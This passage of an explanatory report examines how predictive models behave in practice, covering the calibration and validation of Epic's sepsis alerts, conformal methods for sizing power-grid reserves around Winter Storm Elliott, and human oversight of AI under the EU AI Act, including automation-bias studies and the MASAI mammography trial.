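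Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues estimated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but that most of the remaining alerts would still be false. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts.

### What changes between places and over time

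Bayes' rule shows how a change in the base rate alone affects a calibrated model:

odds of sepsis given the patient's data = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

A patient's odds of sepsis are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the patient's data are in patients with sepsis than in patients without it. Suppose a model is calibrated in Oregon, where 6.4 percent of patients have sepsis, and moves to MetroHealth, where 1.8 percent do. The base-rate odds fall from 0.068 to 0.018, a factor of 3.7. If patients with sepsis look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, the likelihood ratios don't change, and a patient given a 20 percent risk by the model at MetroHealth has a true risk of about 6 percent. Subtracting the same constant from every patient's log odds would correct the probabilities.

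In practice, the patients differ too. A 2023 study tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals on more than 800,000 encounters, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital, which ranged from an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest came from the two hospitals where 12 percent of patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern for version 2 within one health system, with an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients are already very ill and harder to tell apart.

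A model's false alarm rate also depends on patients' age. At an alert score of 25, version 2 wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of Tuttle and colleagues' patients under 34 but 32 percent of those over 69. A hospital whose patient population ages will therefore get more false alarms from an unchanged model.

A model also learns the habits of the staff who take the measurements. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. When researchers at Michigan counted only the predictions made before treatment began, version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, thought some of the inputs might encode the clinicians' own suspicions. Such a model can fail when routines change. If a ward starts testing everyone's blood on admission,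 for example, a blood test no longer indicates that a doctor was worried.

Version 2 seems to depend less on these cues. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

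The definition of the outcome can change too. Sepsis has no single test, so researchers and health agencies use different rules to decide who had it. Dutta and colleagues applied three of these rules to the same 198,494 encounters and the same scores. The last column gives the share of alerts that were correct at the threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity for each definition.

| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alerts |
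|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Differences like these explain part of the dispute over version 1. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and hospitals bill differently. A leader of the 2021 study said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. The problem may recur, because a proposed national measure of hospital deaths is based on the Adult Sepsis Event, and a revised version of that definition is under consideration.

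### When alerts change the outcome

A model can appear miscalibrated because staff acted on its alerts and prevented the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30 percent risk of sepsis, and the hospital alerts staff to any risk above 20 percent. Without alerts, 30 of the patients would develop sepsis, but staff treat infections early and only 15 do. On a reliability diagram, the model now appears to predict twice the true risk. An analyst who recalibrates it on these results will lower the predicted risk for similar patients to 15 percent, which is below the alert threshold. Staff will then receive no alerts for these patients, and their sepsis rate will return to 30 percent.

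Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician has ordered a culture and antibiotics. A doctor who orders both because of an alert therefore helps create the case that the alert predicted.

Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy. They think a large effect is unlikely, because all four health systems had already used version 1's alerts and their sepsis rates did not change when version 2 arrived. The stable rates are only weak evidence for this, since prevented cases and extra recorded cases could cancel each other out.

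### Testing and updating a model on site

A supplier's own figures are a poor substitute for a local test. Patel and colleagues combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. The pooled AUROC for version 1 of the sepsis model was 0.65, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. For a model that predicts death within a year, it was 0.76, while Epic reported 0.89. Epic's figures were not always too high. Its index for predicting which patients will deteriorate scored 0.79 in outside studies and 0.80 in Epic's own, and the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reports for version 2 of the sepsis model is within the range that Wong and colleagues found. But even when an average is accurate, a hospital cannot tell from it where in the range its own result will fall.

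*Local validation* means testing the model on the hospital's own patients. Small hospitals may have too few patients to do this. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together recorded 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, so they would need about 11 months to reach the suggested minimum of 200 for a calibration plot. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for localising version 2, which would take the same two hospitals about 17 months. Small hospitals can use data from larger hospitals in their group, but that reintroduces the differences between sites that localisation is meant to remove.

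The cleanest local test is a *silent run*. The model scores current patients, but staff do not see the results, so the scores cannot influence treatment and create feedback. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 this way from March to August 2024. A silent run delays any benefit and cannot show how staff will respond to alerts. It can also be impractical when a new model replaces an old one. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

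After launch, a hospital has to watch for drift. Dutta and colleagues calculated version 2's AUROC every week and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months and the model was not yet sending alerts. Because AUROC measures only ranking, the hospital has to track calibration as well, but the two small hospitals had about four sepsis cases a week, too few to distinguish drift from chance. Once alerts are live, the hospital also has to separate the model's errors from the effects of the alerts. It could do this by hiding the alerts for a random share of patients, but that would be hard to justify if it believes the alerts save lives.

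A hospital that recalibrates on a fixed schedule doesn't have to detect drift first. But if it uses data from after launch, it can repeat the mistake in the example above by treating the benefit of the alerts as model error. Each update also requires a new alert threshold and another round of testing, and regulators' rules on changing a medical device may apply.

Few developers or hospitals recheck and update their models. In Saelmans and colleagues' review of 56 models in clinical use, 15 (27 percent) had been externally validated, and only 6 of those validations checked calibration. Developers or users had updated 7 of the 56 models (13 percent). The timing of the update was reported for only one of the 7, which was updated two years after development.

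### Whether patients benefit

A model with many false alarms can still be worth having. At Michigan, 13 percent of version 2's alerts were correct when counted by patient, or between six and seven false alarms for each true one. Responding is worthwhile if catching one case of sepsis is worth more than about seven needless checks. That is plausible when the check is a quick look by a nurse, but much less so when it means a course of antibiotics. Responding is harder to justify at 24 false alarms for each true one.

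The alerts can also arrive early enough to help. Across the four health systems, the median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality.

Direct evidence of better outcomes is limited. Epic points to hospitals that have published favourable results with version 1. In the one such study that Dutta and colleagues identify, the odds of a sepsis patient dying in hospital were 44 percent lower after the alerts began. The study compared patients before and after the launch and used billing codes to identify sepsis, so greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the later group, which could have a large effect on the odds. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients before the launch, of whom 20 die. After the launch, it records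 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, and 60 mild cases that staff would once have missed, all of whom survive. The odds of death fall by 43 percent, although the same number of people die.

Saelmans and colleagues found studies of the effect on care for 38 of their 56 clinical models, and these mostly reported improvements. But they rated 86 percent of the publications as at high risk of bias, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures. None of the publications was a randomised trial in routine care. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, so their study cannot show whether version 2's better predictions save lives.

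## Forecast uncertainty and safety margins in power grids

Grid operators forecast quantities, such as the next day's demand and solar output, whereas a sepsis model estimates the chance of a single event. Actual demand and output will almost always differ from the forecast, so operators need to know how large the error could be to decide how much *reserve*, or spare capacity, to hold.

### From a forecast to a reserve

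Power stations other than wind and solar plants have to supply the *net load*, which is demand minus wind and solar output. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez, 2026) defines forecast error as actual net load minus forecast net load. A positive error is a shortage and requires upward reserve, such as a gas plant that can raise its output, while a negative error is a surplus and requires plants that can reduce their output. Operators hold separate reserves for the sudden loss of a power station.

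Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1,200 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a normal distribution, 95 percent of values lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the upward reserve that is sufficient in 95 percent of hours is

1.645 × 1,200 MW ≈ 1,970 MW

If a storm doubles the standard deviation to 2,400 MW, the same reserve equals only 0.82 standard deviations, and the shortage exceeds it about 20 percent of the time.

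The misses also become larger. The shortage left after the operator has used its whole reserve, averaged over all hours, rises elevenfold, from 25 MW to 277 MW, while the number of misses only quadruples. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues call this average the *expected uncovered deviation* and track it alongside the miss rate, in which a shortage of 5 MW beyond the reserve counts the same as one of 5,000 MW.

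A storm can increase the combined forecast error simply by making errors in demand and in wind and solar output coincide. Suppose the demand forecast error has a standard deviation of 960 MW and the wind and solar forecast error has one of 720 MW. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(960² + 720²), or 1,200 MW. If a cold front raises heating demand in the same hours that ice stops the wind turbines, the errors can add in full, giving a combined standard deviation of 1,680 MW.

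The simplest way to set reserve is a fixed rule, but it sets the same reserve in calm weather and in a storm. Other methods estimate the likely forecast error from past errors in similar conditions. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) points out that relying only on past errors leaves out information about the coming day in a probabilistic forecast, such as an unusually wide spread of possible outcomes. In Britain, NESO's Dynamic Reserve Setting project uses machine learning to recommend reserve levels a day ahead from weather and operating data.

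### Forecasting a range and scoring it

A *quantile forecast* gives a value that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. If the 95 percent quantile for net load at 6 pm is 42,000 MW, net load should exceed that on about one such evening in 20. The range between the 5 and 95 percent quantiles is a 90 percent *prediction interval*, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. It serves the same purpose as comparing stated and observed frequencies in a reliability diagram. *Sharpness* is how narrow the intervals are. Of two forecasts with correct coverage, the sharper one is more useful. A forecaster can achieve 90 percent coverage by giving the same wide range every day, but the operator would then pay for as much reserve in calm weather as in a storm.

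*Pinball loss* scores a quantile forecast. For a forecast q of the quantile τ and an outcome y, it is

τ(y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

For a forecast of the 95 percent quantile, the loss is 0.95 for each megawatt by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each megawatt by which it falls below. Raising the forecast slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.95 per megawatt when the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.05 per megawatt when the outcome is lower. On average, these two effects balance when the outcome has a 95 percent chance of being below the forecast, so the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. By the same reasoning, an operator that considers a megawatt of shortage 19 times as costly as a megawatt of idle reserve minimizes its expected cost by holding enough reserve to cover 95 percent of hours.

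The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) judges the whole distribution at once. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most x?", added up over every possible x. The result is in megawatts, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error. Lower is better, as with pinball loss.

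Because the CRPS covers the whole distribution, it can give little weight to an error in the part that matters for reserve. In the storm example, a forecaster who still assumes a standard deviation of 1,200 MW has an expected CRPS only 8 percent worse than one who uses the correct 2,400 MW, but the pinball loss for the 95 percent quantile is 52 percent worse. An operator should therefore compare forecasts by their score at the quantile it will use to set the reserve.

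### Conformal prediction

A model's intervals can be too narrow, just as a classifier's probabilities can be too extreme. *Split conformal prediction* sets the width of the interval from the model's errors on data it has not seen. To set an upward reserve for tomorrow's evening peak, an operator would take these steps:

1. Train the model on part of the past data and hold out the rest, for example 99 days.
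2. Forecast the peak for each held-out day and record the error, actual minus forecast.
3. Sort the errors from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out days and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 99 days and a miss rate of 5 percent, this is the 95th error.
4. Hold that amount as reserve. The forecast plus the reserve is the upper limit for tomorrow's peak.

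If tomorrow is like the 99 held-out days, its forecast error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest held-out error. The formula uses n + 1 because tomorrow is counted along with the n held-out days.

The method guarantees that the outcome will stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any forecasting model and any distribution of errors, because a poor model makes larger errors and so produces a larger reserve. *Conformalized quantile regression* applies the same idea to a model that already gives intervals. It measures how far held-out outcomes fall outside or inside the intervals, then widens or narrows every interval by the adjusted quantile of those distances.

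A utility that needs a limit for its whole system should calibrate on the system-wide total. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) does this for power outages by applying the conformal step to the sum of predicted outages across regions, so the resulting interval reflects how outages in different regions tend to rise together.

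The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the days would not change their joint probabilities. Grid data rarely satisfy this, because seasons change, people install solar panels and habits shift. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. Weekday peak demand there fell by an average of 10.4 percent between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions closed workplaces. Forecast errors from the previous year would have been a poor guide to errors that spring.

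Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all days. Suppose a 90 percent interval contains the outcome on 328 of 360 ordinary days and on one of five storm days. Its coverage for the year is 329 out of 365, or 90.1 percent, even though it missed on four of the five storm days, when the operator most needed it.

An operator could calibrate storm days separately, but a 95 percent limit requires at least 19 of them. With only 18, the formula would set the limit at the 19th smallest error, which does not exist. A region that has a severe freeze once or twice a decade would have to wait many years to collect enough days, and its grid would have changed by then.

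### Adjusting to changing conditions

*Adaptive conformal inference* doesn't assume exchangeability. It corrects the interval according to its own record:

new working miss rate = old working miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − observed miss rate)

The method uses the working miss rate, α, to choose the error quantile, and γ controls how fast this rate changes. Too many misses lower the working rate and widen the next interval, while too few do the opposite.

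Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues tested this on public data from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2022 and 2023, then simulated its use through 2024 and 2025, retraining it every month. They aimed for 90 percent coverage, with 5 percent of hours missed in each direction.

| Method | Hours with too little downward reserve | Hours with too little upward reserve | Average total reserve |
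|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile model alone | 4.95% | 9.27% | 7,535 MW |
| One adaptive correction | about 3.3% | about 6.4% | 8,542 MW |
| Separate correction for each direction | 4.60% | 4.85% | 8,571 MW |

Monthly retraining did not keep the model calibrated. Its intervals covered 85.8 percent of hours, and shortages exceeded the upward reserve almost twice as often as intended. A single correction restored total coverage to about 90 percent, but partly by holding too much downward reserve. Correcting the upward and downward reserves separately fixed this with hardly any more capacity.

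With separate corrections for each direction, miss rates still ranged from 2.5 to 8.7 percent across the hours of the day. Calibrating each hour on its own record narrowed the range to between 3.7 and 5.6 percent but required 2.3 percent more reserve. Adjusting the reserve to the size of the misses reduced the average uncovered shortage from 73 MW to 57 MW, close to the target of 55 MW. It also used 5.3 percent less reserve in total because it moved capacity from the downward to the upward side.

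The method's mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It is only that the average miss rate will approach the target over a long period, whatever the weather. With the study's γ of 0.005 and a starting rate of 10 percent, the gap could still be as large as 25 percentage points after two years. The close match is therefore a finding about Texas in those two years, and another grid would need its own test.

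The correction is also too slow for a sudden storm. ERCOT's deadline for the next day's schedule is 10:00, before the current day's results are complete, so a day's misses first affect the schedule two days later. Even a full day of hourly misses would lower the working miss rate only from 10 to 9.55 percent. The published rates cover the whole two years, with no separate figure for storms. The method can correct a gradual drift, but an operator facing a forecast of record cold needs to add reserve beforehand.

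### Winter Storm Elliott

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the United States. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), the grid operator forecast a peak of 126,968 MW for 23 December, but demand reached 136,010 MW. For 24 December it forecast 121,723 MW, but demand reached 131,113 MW. Both forecasts were too low by more than 9,000 MW, about 7 percent of actual demand.

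Other operators made similar errors. According to S&P Global (2023), the Southwest Power Pool, which covers the central plains, had an error of 9 percent, while grid operators usually aim for no more than 3 percent. MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact to Electric and Natural Gas*, a regional reliability body's summary of a federal inquiry, gives an average error of just under 10 percent across all the forecasts examined for the two days.

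PJM's load forecast used machine learning. PJM's *Short-Term Load Forecasting Overview* (2023) describes an hourly forecast produced by neural networks and by algorithms that search for similar past days, then adjusted by control-room staff. The overview dates from ten months after the storm, but it calls the forecast one of PJM's first uses of machine learning. Some of the models were meant for sudden changes in the weather, but PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and Elliott's cold was outside the range of those data. The data also included no such rapid drop in temperature on a holiday weekend.

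Staff adjustments improved the forecast for 23 December but probably worsened the one for 24 December. On 22 December, the forecasters and control-room staff raised the next day's forecast peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, which was closer to the actual peak but still too low. When early demand on 23 December came in below the forecast, the team concluded that the holiday was reducing consumption and would continue to do so. The final forecast for 24 December was about 2,300 MW below the preliminary one, and the actual peak was higher than both.

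PJM attributes the errors to extreme weather combined with the holiday. Elliott shows that several models can fail together when they are trained on the same short history. It is not evidence that neural networks in particular are unsuitable, because a simpler statistical model trained on the same three years would have lacked the same examples.

ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) says that forecasts misjudged when the cold front would reach Texas and how intense it would be. S&P Global reported that an upgrade to ERCOT's main forecasting system, installed on 6 December, had also made the system count the effect of holidays twice. The supplier denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT had not had time to test the changes. ERCOT used other forecasts instead, including those from a backup system that relied on only one weather provider and had larger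 errors than the main system would have had. Demand reached 73,658 MW on 22 December, compared with a forecast of 67,775 MW.

PJM had enough reserve to cover the error in its demand forecast. The operator began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity, 31,000 MW more than the forecast peak. But the cold that raised demand also disabled power stations. By the next morning, about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable. PJM learned of 92 percent of the forced outages either less than an hour beforehand or after they had happened. On 23 December, customers with contracts to cut their consumption in an emergency cut it by about 1,100 MW, compared with the 4,336 MW that PJM expected.

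PJM avoided cutting off customers by using emergency measures, including limits on exports to its neighbours. Two neighbouring utilities in Kentucky, Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities, cut supply for about four hours in total, by more than 300 MW at the worst point, according to the federal energy regulator, FERC (2023). A reserve calculation that treats demand errors and power station failures as independent will underestimate how much capacity such a storm can remove.

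### Machine-learning forecasts in extreme weather

Demand forecasts depend on weather forecasts, and a small error in temperature can cause a large error in forecast demand. On PJM's hottest days, demand changes by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit. Better weather models could therefore reduce the reserve a grid needs, provided they also work in extreme weather.

Recent evidence favours AI for forecasting heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared probabilistic forecasts from AI models with those from the main physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models did better in every region and at every lead time tested, missed fewer heat records and were better calibrated for extreme temperatures. Measurements from weather stations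 confirmed the results.

Earlier studies of how well AI models predict extreme weather had conflicting results. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites one that found AI models worse than physics-based ones at predicting record heat, cold and wind, and another, by Olivetti and Messori (2024), that found them marginally better for the most extreme 5 percent of heat and wind events. These definitions of an extreme differ greatly, because a model can have many examples of the hottest 5 percent of days but none of a new record.

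Wessel and colleagues blame many of the poor results on comparing single-number forecasts of different quantities. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20 percent chance of 42°C and an 80 percent chance of 35°C, it will forecast 36.4°C, and if the temperature reaches 42°C it will appear to have missed the heatwave. A probabilistic forecast can include the 20 percent chance, which the operator needs to set a reserve. But the study covers only heat, so it doesn't settle how AI models would handle another winter storm like Elliott.

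Tests of demand forecasts provide less information about extremes. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (2026) compares machine-learning models on seven US grids by average percentage error, but an average over ordinary days cannot show how the models perform in a record freeze. Adding weather data improved forecasts most where those based on past demand alone were weakest, such as Texas and New England, and less in the Midwest, where temperatures vary more.

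To show how a model handles unfamiliar conditions, a test period has to contain kinds of events that are missing from the training data. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) tests a model for Texas on a period that includes an Arctic outbreak in January 2024. The model had already been trained on data from a severe Texas winter storm, Uri, in February 2021, whereas PJM's models had no comparable example before Winter Storm Elliott.

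Enverus, a company that sells forecasts, claims that its day-ahead demand forecasts for the grid operator PJM had an average error of 1.83 percent between 26 and 30 January 2026, compared with 3.89 percent for PJM's own forecasts. The company evaluated its own product, and five days are too few to show which forecast is generally better.

Those five days followed Winter Storm Fern, when the large US operators overestimated demand, having underestimated it during Elliott. Forecasts for the peak hours at PJM, ERCOT and the Midwestern operator MISO were 5 to 12 percent above actual demand, according to FactSet. PJM told S&P Global that the weather on 27 January was slightly warmer than forecast and that schools and businesses had stayed closed. FactSet notes that operators often have an incentive to forecast high, because spare capacity is better than a blackout. When a demand forecast includes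 a deliberate margin, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap between forecast and actual demand was a mistake.

### What operators publish

PJM publishes its average forecast errors, but a monthly average can hide large errors on a few days. *System Operations Report* (Chen, 2023) gives an average error of 2.08 percent for all hours of December 2022 and 2.20 percent for the daily peaks, although the month included Winter Storm Elliott. Errors of 1.9 percent on 29 days and 7 percent on the other two, for example, would average only 2.2 percent. The report also charts the error at each day's peak, so readers can see which days had large errors.

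Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the federal and Texas regulators, told S&P Global that the average is a "wholly inappropriate" measure because the size of the misses is what matters. She also said the industry has no standards for forecast accuracy.

To show whether its stated uncertainty was right, a grid operator would have to publish the quantiles or intervals it issued before each day and how often demand stayed within them, and report results for storms and other extreme conditions separately. A record of daily errors is not enough, even if it is complete. PJM's overview of its forecasting describes daily error reviews and a monthly written explanation, but no check of coverage.

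Outsiders can do part of this work where the raw data are public. ERCOT publishes its demand forecasts, its median forecasts for wind and solar output, and the actual figures. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues used these to reconstruct what the operator knew before each day's deadline and to calculate the errors. Outsiders can use the results to test a new method of setting reserve, but they cannot tell from median forecasts alone how uncertain the operator believed each day to be.

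## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

PJM's staff had the authority to correct the demand forecasts for Winter Storm Elliott, but one of their two adjustments probably made the error larger. Authority to correct an AI system helps only if the person who has it can tell when the system is wrong and in which direction.

### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight works only when the supervisor meets four conditions. *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or its effects. *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the system, the situation and the likely results of intervening. *Self-control* includes staying attentive, which a tired supervisor may be unable to do. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly.

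A person with too little time can neither work out what is wrong nor act on it, which is why the European switching tool has a 15-minute limit.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a search for signs of trouble. A sign has to reach the supervisor, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In the water utility example, no sign reached the operator. The Kenyan clinicians saw the red alerts but failed at interpretation, often misjudging the advice.

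Motivation depends partly on the employer. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, suggests that supervisors who find the work meaningful are more likely to want to do it well. This is plausible, but the workshops did not measure whether these supervisors catch more errors.

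### What Article 14 secures

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt.

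The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that the output is wrong | Information about the system's limits, help with interpreting its output, awareness of automation bias | What share of errors people must be able to catch |
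| Time to respond | A stop button or similar procedure | How long a person has before harm occurs |
| Authority to change the outcome | The ability to override the system, and supervisors with authority | How an employer treats staff who override it often |
| Motivation | Nothing specific | Workload, targets and incentives |

The Act does most to secure authority. "Support" could be read to include enough staff and time, but neither article says so. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis or a switching plan.

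Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Some received ordinary advice from a language model on six cases, while others received advice with serious errors planted in three of them. Those given the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

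None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in electricity and water supply. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose 1,000 patients have a cancer that is visible on a scan. The AI misses 5 percent of these cancers, and a clinician working alone misses 10 percent. If a cancer counts as caught when either of them flags it, the share missed is

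P(AI misses) × P(clinician misses, given that the AI missed)

If the AI's and the clinician's errors are independent, the clinician also misses 10 percent of the 50 patients the AI missed, which leaves 5 undetected, or 0.5 percent. If the clinician relies on the AI and catches only half of its misses, 25 patients go undetected, or 2.5 percent, which is five times as many even though the AI performs no worse.

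Errors can coincide even if the clinician never sees the AI's answer, because some cancers are hard for both to detect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cancers are faint. The AI misses 40 of the faint ones and 10 of the other 900, and the clinician misses 60 of the faint ones and 40 of the others. Their overall miss rates are still 5 and 10 percent. But even if their errors are independent within each group, both will miss about 24 of the faint cancers (100 × 0.4 × 0.6) and fewer than one of the others. That total is almost as high as it was when the clinician relied on the AI.

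The formula also assumes that the clinician never dismisses a correct alert. In practice, the clinician usually makes the final decision. If the clinician catches half of the AI's misses but also dismisses 2 percent of its 950 correct alerts, those dismissals leave 19 more patients untreated.

| Arrangement | Cancers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 |
| AI and clinician, independent errors | 5 |
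| AI and clinician, some cancers hard for both | 24 |
| AI and a clinician who catches half of its misses | 25 |
| The same, but the clinician also dismisses 2% of correct alerts | 44 |

Once the clinician dismisses more than about 2.6 percent of correct alerts, the pair misses more cancers than the AI alone. The clinician may still be worth having, because dismissing false alerts spares healthy patients further tests.

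### When the AI is wrong

This arithmetic depends most on how often people catch the AI's errors when they can see its answer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured something close to this. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

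| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps combine the help that readers got from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they are larger than the harm alone. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and a real tool would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. If inexperienced readers responded the same way to a tool that was wrong 5 percent of the time, they would rate about 77 percent of mammograms correctly. However, people who rarely see a tool fail might trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced radiologists too, but it does not measure how often this happens in routine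 screening.

A smaller study suggests that experience can protect people from false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of those scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. The rate fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune.

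An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI but 39 percent with it. At these rates, a reader in the example above would fail to detect about 15 of the AI's 50 misses when working without it, and about 31 when working with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this result is also not an estimate for everyday practice.

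People may respond similarly to human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. A hospital that replaced the AI with a senior colleague's opinion would still have to guard against misplaced trust.

### The Swedish screening trial

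None of these experiments shows whether AI makes a whole screening programme better or worse. The best evidence on that question comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

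Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. But a programme can detect more cancers by finding slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

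Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI-supported group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure, since the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, but it did not show that AI-supported screening was better.

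AI-supported screening raised sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The trial calculated sensitivity from the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives or lead to needless treatment, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

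MASAI is also consistent with the eye-tracking study. Readers may have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, while the AI's flags helped the programme find more cancers overall.

### Loss of skill

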